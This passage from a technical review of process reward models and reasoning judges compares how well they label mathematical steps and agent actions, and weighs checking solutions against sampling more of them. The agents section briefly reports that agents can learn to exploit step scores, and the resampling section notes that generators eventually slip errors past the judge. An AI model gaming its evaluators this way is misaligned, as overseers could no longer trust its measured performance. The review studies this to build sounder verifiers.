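Research mathematics is also where judges still miss the most errors. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors later disclosed 109 errors in total. Eight pooled runs of GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors, with or without modules. The judge also flagged several other places per paper, some of which may be real errors that the authors never reported.

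Their other test uses proofs that AI systems wrote for First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referee the attempts. The judge had to explain each error as well as locate it. In a single run at its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors that the referees had identified, and 76% of its objections were right. Checking the proofs in modules raised the share of errors found to 66%. The 16 proofs contained only 24 errors, so the improvement is about three errors. Barkallah and colleagues also kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, and proofs that divide experts are probably harder to judge.

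## Judging whether a step will pay off later

A judge of proofs has to decide only whether each step is valid. A developer who uses a PRM to guide a search, or to reward a generator during training, often also wants to know whether the step brings the solution closer to the answer. In the pencil problem, "64 is a power of two" is correct but doesn't help find the fraction, while the false cancellation leads directly to the right answer. Zhao and colleagues wanted a positive label in GenPRM's training data to mark a step that is both correct and beneficial, meaning that it makes the right answer easier to reach.

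### Estimating value from completions

The value of a partial solution is the probability that a particular generator will succeed from there. Developers estimate it from completions, as in Math-Shepherd. If c out of M completions reach the known answer, the estimate is

V = c / M

With the 16 completions that Xiong and colleagues use, the estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points when the true value is 50%. The simplest labelling rule marks a step positive if at least one completion succeeds. If the true value is 10%, this rule still labels the step negative 18.5% of the time, because all 16 completions fail with probability 0.9¹⁶.

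Standard training treats c/M as the exact value. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, instead train a classifier PRM to predict the value μ together with a second number, κ, that expresses how reliable the prediction is. The two give a standard deviation of

√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A predicted value of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.20 if κ is 4 and 0.05 if κ is 99. When the PRM was used to choose among 16 solutions, with a penalty for those with many uncertain steps, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard PRM, depending on the base model. A PRM can therefore provide a useful estimate of uncertainty about a step's value without writing a verification chain.

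### Labels for progress

The value V describes the whole partial solution, not just its latest step. A pointless remark therefore gets a high value if the solution is nearly finished, and even an excellent step gets a low value when the solution is almost hopeless. Progress labels correct for this by comparing the value before the step, V₀, with the value after it, V₁.

GenPRM's 80% rule is a label of this kind, since it requires V₁/V₀ to be at least 0.8. StepWiser has a similar rule with an adjustable threshold, and another that adds the new value to a measure of improvement:

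V₁ + α × (B₁ − B₀), where B = 1 − (1 − V)ⁿ

B is the chance that at least one of n completions succeeds, and α weights the improvement. The step is positive if the sum is above zero. Zhao and colleagues also tried the simple difference, V₁ − V₀.

Xiong and colleagues argue for progress labels using two example steps, one that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The table adds a third step that ruins a promising solution. It uses n = 4 and α = 1 for illustration, and a threshold of zero for the difference.

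| Rule | 10% to 50% | 60% to 55% | 60% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: V₁ above 0 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 5.00, positive | 0.92, positive | 0.08, negative |
| Ratio above 1 | 5.00, positive | 0.92, negative | 0.08, negative |
| Difference above 0 | 0.40, positive | −0.05, negative | −0.55, negative |
| StepWiser's sum above 0 | 1.09, positive | 0.53, positive | −0.74, negative |

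GenPRM's rule doesn't separate the two steps in the original example, and neither does StepWiser's sum unless α is above about 36. In practice, these rules mainly catch steps that greatly reduce the success rate. The stricter rules separate the two steps, but a fall from 60% to 55% is too small to measure reliably. With 16 completions before the step and 16 after it, the difference has a standard error of 17 percentage points.

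That noise probably explains why Zhao and colleagues got poor results when they required the ratio to exceed 1. Suppose a harmless step leaves the success rate at 60%, and the rate is estimated from 64 completions before the step and 64 after. Requiring a ratio above 1 would reject the step about half the time, while a threshold of 0.8 would reject it about 6% of the time. The lower threshold helps less on hard problems. At a success rate of 5%, it would reject a harmless step about a third of the time, even with 128 completions per estimate.

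GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one chain per step when trained on ratio labels, and 73.2 when trained on plain labels. The small gain suggests that a sharp fall in the success rate is a slightly better sign of an error than a complete absence of successes. ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, so these scores don't show that either version can predict which steps will help later.

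### Why longer reasoning might help less with value

The problem and the steps so far contain the information a judge needs to decide whether a step is correct, even if working it out is hard. Whether the step will pay off later also depends on the model that continues the solution. For example, turning a geometry problem into a long algebraic equation is a good step if that model is reliable at algebra and a bad one otherwise.

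Suppose two generators are equally likely to have written a step, and one succeeds from that point 80% of the time and the other 20%. A judge that can't tell which one wrote it minimises its expected squared error by predicting 50%, which is off by 30 points either way. Thinking longer can't reduce that error unless the text contains some clue to the generator's ability. By this argument, the benefit of extra reasoning should level off sooner for judging a step's value than for judging its correctness.

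The text often does contain such clues, and a judge can reason about how the solution is likely to continue. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built such a judge in *Bringing Value Models Back*. Its prompt includes the generator's size and average success rate. The judge assesses the problem's difficulty, infers the generator's ability from what it has written, looks for progress or errors, and gives a score from 0 to 10, which software converts into a probability.

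Shan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why reasoning should help. A classifier PRM computes its score in a fixed number of layers, and some value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that a model of fixed depth can't solve all such problems in one pass, however wide it is, whereas a model that writes out intermediate steps can. But this result covers only worst cases and assumes that the chain can grow with the size of the problem. Checking correctness can also require many sequential steps, so the theory doesn't predict whether reasoning helps more with correctness labels or value labels.

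#### What happened when a judge reasoned about value

In the experiment, judges estimated the value of partial solutions by one fixed generator, Qwen3-8B-Base. The reasoning judge first imitated chains written by GPT-5 and then learned from results. For an estimate v and an outcome r of 1 or 0, its reward was

R = 1 − (r − v)²

This reward is highest on average when the estimate matches the generator's actual success rate. If the generator succeeds 60% of the time, an estimate of 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.76, while an estimate of 1 gets 0.60.

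The reasoning judge had a mean squared error of 0.053, against 0.067 for a classifier. It did better by a wider margin on unfamiliar material. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, its error was 0.025 against 0.052, and on the science questions of GPQA it was 0.030 against 0.058. It was also better at picking the most valuable of several possible next segments:

| Candidates | Picking at random | Classifier | Reasoning judge |
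|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

These results count against the strong claim that reasoning can't help estimate a step's value. The reasoning judge's error fell with size, while the classifier's error stayed about the same between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters.

Some of the gain has other sources. In a separate comparison, the reasoning judge's error rose from 0.051 to 0.058 when it was neither given information about the generator nor told to infer the generator's ability, so these hints may account for almost half of its lead. Some of the rest may come from judging correctness. In one example, the judge rates a sound partial solution at 0.6, then notices that the generator has wrongly dismissed a valid solution and lowers its estimate to 0.1. The judge could predict failure from this error without forecasting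 how the generator would continue.

Knowledge of the generator seems to matter more than general reasoning ability. GPT-5, prompted but not trained for the task, had an error of 0.129 with the hints and 0.164 without them, which correspond to typical misses of 36 and 40 percentage points. The trained judge, which started from an 8-billion-parameter model, typically missed by 23 points. GPT-5 may also have used the 0-to-10 scale differently, and rescaling its answers would show how much of the gap that explains.

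Comparing a judge that reasons with one that doesn't doesn't show whether longer reasoning helps less with judging a step's value than with judging its correctness. A researcher could test this by labeling the same steps for both value and correctness, then running one judge on both tasks at low, medium and high reasoning settings. If longer reasoning does help less with value, the judge's accuracy on value should stop improving at a lower setting than its accuracy on correctness.

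### When the steps are actions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools, such as a search engine, a command line or a shop's order database. Its steps are actions, and whether they pay off depends on how the environment responds and what the agent does next.

Agents also succeed despite poor steps. *AgentLens* (2026) examines 1,815 attempts by eight models to fix real software bugs. Depending on the model, 0.5% to 23.2% of runs count as "lucky passes", which pass the tests despite chaotic trial and error. Value labels based only on passing would tend to be favorable for the steps in such runs.

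Judges for agents differ in what they score:

- **Web agents:** the benchmark in *Web-Shepherd* (2025) gives a PRM five possible actions and checks whether it scores the preferred one highest, which requires a comparison rather than a label of right or wrong.
- **Search and reasoning agents:** *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes reasoning judges in this area as under-explored. It cites Atom-Searcher, in which an untrained Qwen3 model scores each step, and PPR, in which a PRM applies a fixed set of principles. It objects that agents can learn to exploit such step scores, and its own judge also writes a critique.
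- **Software agents:** *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a PRM that scores the process against a rubric.
- **Scientific tool use:** the PRM in *SCI-PRM* (2026) reads the tool calls and their outputs and returns a number. Its training labels are automatic true-or-false judgments of each step, so it is closer to a judge of correctness than of value.

#### Human labels for agents' steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of judges with and without reasoning on agents' steps. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Trying to open a web page that turns out not to exist, for example, gets a 0. Later steps that depend on an error also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something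 unrelated.

The table shows, for each of five judges, the share of steps it labelled as the experts did and the share of runs in which it found the first harmful step or correctly reported that there was none.

| Judge | Steps, without thinking | Steps, with thinking | First error, without | First error, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 63.2% | 40.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
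| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4% | 75.9% | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 57.5% |

Thinking helped most judges, especially at finding the first error. However, GPT-5.2-Chat, which doesn't think at length, beat the thinking version, scoring 74.8% on steps and 61.1% on first errors. Its lead came mainly from tasks with many turns of conversation or tool use. Fan and colleagues suggest that its training suits dialogue better. The two models differ in more than how long they reason, so the gap may not be due to thinking.

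Based on the published shares of each label, a judge that gave every step +1 would agree with the experts about 63% of the time. With thinking enabled, Qwen3-8B only matches this baseline. The benchmark's strongest judges also gave too many +1 labels, the same leniency that weak judges showed on proofs.

Neutral steps were the hardest to label. Fan and colleagues explain that the usefulness of such a step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent does or doesn't use what it found. This fits the argument that a step's value is hard to judge, although the judges read the complete run and so didn't have to predict what happened later. Neutral steps may also be hard to label because the boundary between helping a little and not helping is vague. Only about 5% of the steps are neutral, so a judge can be poor at recognising them and still do well on this benchmark.

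Models can learn to make these judgments to some extent. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the runs, rewarding it for matching the labels, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The benchmark has only 200 tasks, each with five runs, so some of that gain could come from the model having seen the same tasks in training.

### Judging a plan before it runs

A judge has to look ahead when it reviews actions that the agent hasn't carried out yet. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested this with known good plans. They replaced one action with a wrong one that the software would still accept, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer hadn't requested. The judge then reviewed the last one, two, three, five or eight actions, ending with the altered one, and separately reviewed the same actions without the change. Its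 score is

J = share of faulty plans rejected − share of sound plans rejected

A judge that rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The team ran the open model Qwen3-32B, with and without thinking, on plans for a retail service and on AppWorld, where agents operate several apps.

| Actions reviewed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, thinking on | 0.725 | 0.721 | 0.496 | 0.315 | 0.029 |
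| Retail, thinking off | 0.516 | 0.289 | 0.374 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| AppWorld, thinking on | 0.493 | 0.305 | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.231 |
| AppWorld, thinking off | 0.342 | 0.249 | 0.221 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

On retail plans, the judge's score fell by 0.70 between one action and eight with thinking on, and by 0.48 with thinking off. The drop was larger with thinking on because the score started higher. Thinking helped a great deal on short plans but made no difference on plans of eight actions, where the judge rejected almost everything in both modes. In AppWorld, thinking had no clear effect on how steeply the score fell between two actions and eight. The retail figures come from about 30 sound plans, so small differences between them mean little.

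Changing the amount of reasoning made little difference for a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model gave each retail plan a probability of error, and Han and colleagues measured how often a faulty plan got a higher probability than a sound one. With one action to review, this happened 99.0% of the time at the highest reasoning effort and 98.7% at the lowest. With eight actions, the figures were 66.2% and 65.2%.

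#### What the judge can't see

With each added action, there was one more result the judge couldn't see. If a plan looks up an order and then changes it, a judge reviewing both actions in advance doesn't know what the lookup will return. In a separate test on retail plans, Han and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B different substitutes for the missing results, including predictions by Qwen2.5-14B based on the goal, the history and the planned actions.

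| What the judge saw in place of results | J, 5 actions | J, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.108 | 0.035 |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| Predicted results | 0.299 | 0.082 |
| Actual results | 0.450 | 0.490 |

In retail, the judge rejected 94% of sound eight-action plans without the actual results and 29% with them, so missing information caused much of the problem there. In AppWorld, actual results removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms, and filler helped at least as much as predictions did.

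This experiment tests whether a judge can reason forward. In retail plans with five actions, predicting the results recovered about half of the lost information, but in plans with eight it worked no better than filler. The predictions matched the actual contents for 63% of fields in two-action plans, 27% in five-action plans and 6.5% in eight-action plans. A mistake about one result probably spoils the predictions that build on it. A model larger than the 14-billion-parameter predictor might predict further ahead, but Han and colleagues didn't test one.

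Predicting the response to a step should be easier when the judge can read what determines that response. In *SWE-World* (2026), the judge reads a software agent's final patch and the unit tests, works out in writing what each test would do, and then gives its verdict. The code determines most of the outcome, so less depends on facts the judge can't see. But a single failing test makes the patch wrong. If the judge predicted each of 20 tests correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, it would get all of them right only 82% of the time.

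### Checking the environment instead of predicting it

A judge with access to the environment can look up some facts instead of guessing them. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents such a judge for finished reports, spreadsheets and other documents. The judge compares ten attempts at the same task by the same underlying model. Where the attempts disagree, it looks for evidence in the source files, and where they agree, it looks for reasons they might all be wrong.

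In their illustration, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third gives 120 million. The files show that the first figure comes from a superseded draft and that the currency should be euros, so the correct answer is 120 million euros. All three attempts got the currency wrong, and a majority vote would also have chosen the wrong amount.

Such mistakes were common in ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. These votes were among finished outputs, but shared mistakes make voting among verification chains fail for the same reason. Voting also did badly in the closest test on agent plans, where Han and colleagues took the majority of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts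 on one, two, three, five and eight retail actions. The majority's J was 0.272, compared with 0.602 for the verdicts on two actions alone.

Using VeriHarness to choose among the ten attempts raised average scores over a single attempt by 4.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8. A judge with the same access to the files but no set procedure gained about half as much. All the main runs used a high thinking level, so they don't show whether longer reasoning would have helped.

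A finished document has no later steps to predict. In the middle of a task, a judge can use the same approach for actions that are safe to try, such as reading a file or running code in a copy of the environment. For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, it still has to predict whether the action is a good idea.

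## Spending compute on checking or on more solutions

Every check uses compute that the generator could have spent on another solution. When a problem has a short answer, extra solutions are useful even without a judge, because a majority vote can pick the most common answer. For a developer who wants correct answers, more accurate step labels are therefore worthwhile only if they add more correct answers than spending the same compute on extra solutions would.

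### What a check costs

Suppose a generator writes N solutions of S tokens each, and the judge checks each solution with K chains of V tokens. The total number of tokens is

cost = N × (S + K × V)

The table uses eight solutions of 1,000 tokens and chains of 2,000 tokens, with a generator and a judge of the same size.

| Chains per solution | Tokens for eight checked solutions | Unchecked solutions at the same cost |
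|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 24 |
| 4 | 72,000 | 72 |
| 32 | 520,000 | 520 |

Sampling more solutions doesn't always make a vote more accurate. Suppose 20% of a generator's solutions to a problem reach the right answer and 30% reach the same wrong answer. A vote over many solutions will pick the wrong answer. Now suppose a judge accepts 90% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones, and only accepted solutions count. The right answer then gets votes from 18% of all solutions and the wrong one from 6%, so the right answer wins.

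Checking therefore changes the outcome mainly on problems where the right answer appears among the sampled solutions, but less often than some wrong answer. If the right answer is the most common, a large enough vote finds it without a judge, and if it never appears, a judge can't select it.

### Eight checked solutions against 64

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reports that using compute to check solutions worked better than using it to generate more. Three generators (Eurus-2-SFT, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) each wrote 64 solutions per problem on seven benchmarks: AIME24, AMC23, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math in mathematics, LeetCode in programming, and GPQA in science. Reasoning judges chose among eight solutions, while direct judges, which write no reasoning, chose among all 64. Kim and colleagues counted compute as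 parameters times tokens, for generator and judge together. They report that the reasoning judges did better by 4.30 to 6.63% within a fixed budget.

The table shows average accuracy over the 21 combinations of generator and benchmark. A single solution without a judge was right 38.2% of the time.

| Judge | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (outcome reward model) | 44.8% | 45.4% |
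| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (classifier) | 45.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (classifier) | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 50.1% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 52.0% | Not tested |

The upper end of the reported range matches the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge's lead over the outcome reward model. The reasoning judge leads the strongest direct judge, the 72-billion-parameter classifier, by only 1.4 points. A lead that small could easily be due to chance, since Kim and colleagues give a 96% confidence interval of 47.6 to 55.6 for this reasoning judge in a repeated best-of-8 test.

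Weak judges can also do worse with more solutions, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the judge overrates. One classifier, RLHFlow's Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral, picked right answers 40.2% of the time from two solutions and 35.5% from 64, which is worse than using a single solution without a judge. Kim and colleagues found this problem severe for direct judges on programming tasks, where reasoning judges kept improving up to eight solutions.

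The compute needed for checking depends heavily on the sizes of the two models. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter judge, eight checked solutions take about as much compute as ten unchecked ones. If a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 32-billion-parameter judge write the same numbers of tokens as in that example, eight checked solutions take as much compute as 118 unchecked ones. Calling the judge separately for each step would increase both figures.

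The advantage partly carried over to other subjects. On questions from economics, engineering and law, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge averaged 58.3% with eight solutions, while the best direct judge averaged 55.1% with 64. But on law questions answered by Llama-3.1-70B, a direct judge did better, reaching 51.0% compared with 47.5% for the reasoning judge.

A reasoning model can also choose among its own solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised its accuracy on AIME24 from 50.0% to 66.7% by judging eight of its attempts. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B chose among 64 attempts by the same generator, accuracy fell to 40.0%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so these figures correspond to 15, 20 and 12 correct answers.

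### Checking against a plain vote

That paper's full table of best-of-N results has no row for majority voting. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N with majority voting at equal compute. Its judge writes a chain of thought about the whole solution and gives one verdict, so the results concern checking in general rather than step labels. The same model generates and judges solutions, in some cases after fine-tuning on verifications by GPT-4o. In the main experiments, each solution's score is the average of the judge's scores over up to 32 chains, and the solution with the highest average is selected.

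With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, checking each solution with 32 chains matched the accuracy of voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But each chain could be twice as long as a solution, so generating and checking one solution could take as much compute as generating 65. At equal compute, voting was more accurate at low budgets, and its accuracy levelled off at around 128 solutions. Checking needed eight times as much compute to match voting.

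| Model | Problems | Compute to match voting | Largest reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned as judge | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as judge | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned as judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost double | 256× |

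The gains on MATH were measured on 128 problems, so 3.8 percentage points is about five problems. The pattern across models is better evidence than any single row. It also fits the earlier argument about votes, because checking helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong. The relative gain was as high as 30% on the hardest level of MATH.

The quality of the judge also affects how much compute is needed before checking works better than generating more solutions. The fine-tuned Llama judge matched the prompted judge's accuracy with up to 16 times less compute.

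Singhi and colleagues then asked how to divide a growing budget C between solutions and checks. In the notation used here, the best numbers for the fine-tuned Llama judge grew as

N ∝ C^0.57 and K ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the budget, a developer should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many verification chains per solution.

#### Why the two results are compatible

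The two papers compare reasoning judges with different alternatives. Kim and colleagues show that reasoning judges beat direct judges, which are easier to beat than a majority vote. In the best-of-8 test by Zhang and colleagues, majority voting did slightly better than the classifiers they trained on completion-based and human labels. Kim and colleagues had already sampled 64 solutions per problem, so they could have included majority voting in their comparison without generating anything more.

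A small judge can check a large generator's solutions with little compute, but Singhi and colleagues always used the same model to generate and judge solutions. Most of their judges were also ordinary language models with short chains of thought. The reasoning model, QwQ-32B, needed the least extra compute for its gain, but it was tested on different problems.

Their comparison may also slightly understate the benefit of checking. Picking the single highest-scoring solution ignores how often each answer occurs. A vote weighted by the judge's scores would use both the scores and the frequencies, and it might catch up with plain voting at a lower budget.

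The choice between checking solutions and generating more of them for a majority vote rarely arises for proofs and most programs, because good solutions seldom have the same text and there is no short answer to count. The alternatives to checking are then other kinds of judge or running tests.

### Guided search

Unlike best-of-N, guided search uses the judge's scores before the solutions are finished, so the generator wastes less work on solutions that have already gone wrong.

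Khalifa and colleagues tested ThinkPRM with more compute spent on checking and with more solutions. In best-of-N on 100 problems from MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter version matched or beat a classifier trained from the same model at every number of solutions. Its leads in physics and programming were largest when there were many solutions. In physics, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply at 32 solutions, which accounts for part of ThinkPRM's 8-point lead.

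In beam search with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat its matching classifier by about 5 points. With 16 beams, it beat RLHFlow's DeepSeek-based PRM, a larger classifier trained on far more data, by more than 7 points. Averaging four chains for each score added more than another 5 points.

All these comparisons fix the number of solutions or beams but not the compute. This matters more in search than in best-of-N, because the judge scores each solution repeatedly as it grows. If each chain checks every step so far, a ten-step solution takes 55 step checks with one chain per score and 220 with four. The four-chain result shows that better scores improve the search, but not that four chains work better than using the same compute for more beams.

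### Revising and resampling

A generator can also use a judge's written critique to fix its solutions. Zhao and colleagues gave GenPRM's critiques to Gemma-3-12b-it, which revised its solutions to AMC23 problems three times. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 74.0%, then to 76.2% and 76.9%, so 7.1 of the 10 points gained came from the first round.

GenPRM's checks average about 2,770 tokens on MATH. If a solution takes 1,000 tokens, three rounds of critique and revision use about as many tokens as 12 solutions without checks. A vote over 12 solutions or three revisions without critique would be a fair comparison. Zhao and colleagues report neither, so some of the gain may come from giving Gemma another try.

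Xiong and colleagues use StepWiser earlier, to check each chunk as the generator writes it. If StepWiser rejects a chunk, the generator discards it and samples a replacement from the same point. The finished solution stays about as long as usual, and later chunks don't build on the rejected one.

To see which kind of judge suits this method, suppose a solution has seven chunks, each attempt at a chunk is right 90% of the time, and the generator retries each chunk until the judge accepts it.

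| | No judge | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right chunks accepted | – | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong chunks rejected | – | 70% | 90% |
| Balanced F1 | – | 79 | 72 |
| Solutions without a wrong chunk | 48% | 78% | 88% |
| Attempts per chunk | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The strict judge has the lower balanced F1, but resampling with it produces more solutions that are sound. Its false alarms only lead to extra attempts, while an error that a judge misses stays in the solution. A developer who chooses a judge for resampling by its ProcessBench score could therefore choose the wrong one.

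*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives this asymmetry a theoretical basis. It proves that a generator with only a small chance of writing a correct next step can become reliable if a learned judge repeatedly filters its attempts. The rate of wrong solutions depends on the errors the judge misses. False alarms mostly lead the system to retry or give up on the problem.

Their judge learns from feedback on solutions that its own decisions helped to shape. This matters because resampling changes the solutions the judge receives. A generator that resamples until a solution passes will eventually produce errors the judge misses. Balcan and colleagues show that a judge trained only on solutions filtered by an expert can miss many more errors once it does the filtering itself.

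### Checking more where it matters

Most steps are easy to judge, so a developer can use less compute on them. For example, if the majority of five chains decides a step's label, the judge can stop as soon as three agree, because the remaining chains can't change the result. This takes 3.3 chains on average when each chain is right 90% of the time, and 4.1 when each is right 60% of the time.

Another way to reduce compute is to check whole solutions first and run step checks only on those that pass. Kim and colleagues found that this filter also improved selection. If three of eight ten-step solutions pass, the number of step checks falls from 80 to 30.

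Deciding which steps need a long check is harder. Khalifa and colleagues suggest matching the compute to the difficulty of the problem, because ThinkPRM's advantage was greatest on hard problems, but they don't test this. Dyve, a 14-billion-parameter judge by Zhong and colleagues, chooses between a fast and a slow check for each step. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it scored 55.8 on ProcessBench, far below the 75.2 of the smaller GenPRM with one chain. The two judges also differ in their training data, so we can't tell from the scores whether the fast checks caused the gap.

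Any such method needs a way to flag labels that may be wrong without using much compute. The classifier in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) estimates how reliable each of its scores is, so a developer could send only the unreliable scores to a reasoning judge. Disagreement between chains is another signal, but a weak one, with an AUROC of 0.68 as measured by Ye and colleagues. At that AUROC, if a fifth of all labels are wrong and uncertainty follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong labels, rechecking the most uncertain fifth of the steps would reach only about 36% of the wrong labels, compared with 20% for steps chosen at random.

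A method that checks only the points on which attempts disagree would also accept every mistake they share. In the 2026 tests of VeriHarness on agents' work, about a third of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong, and such a method would have accepted them.
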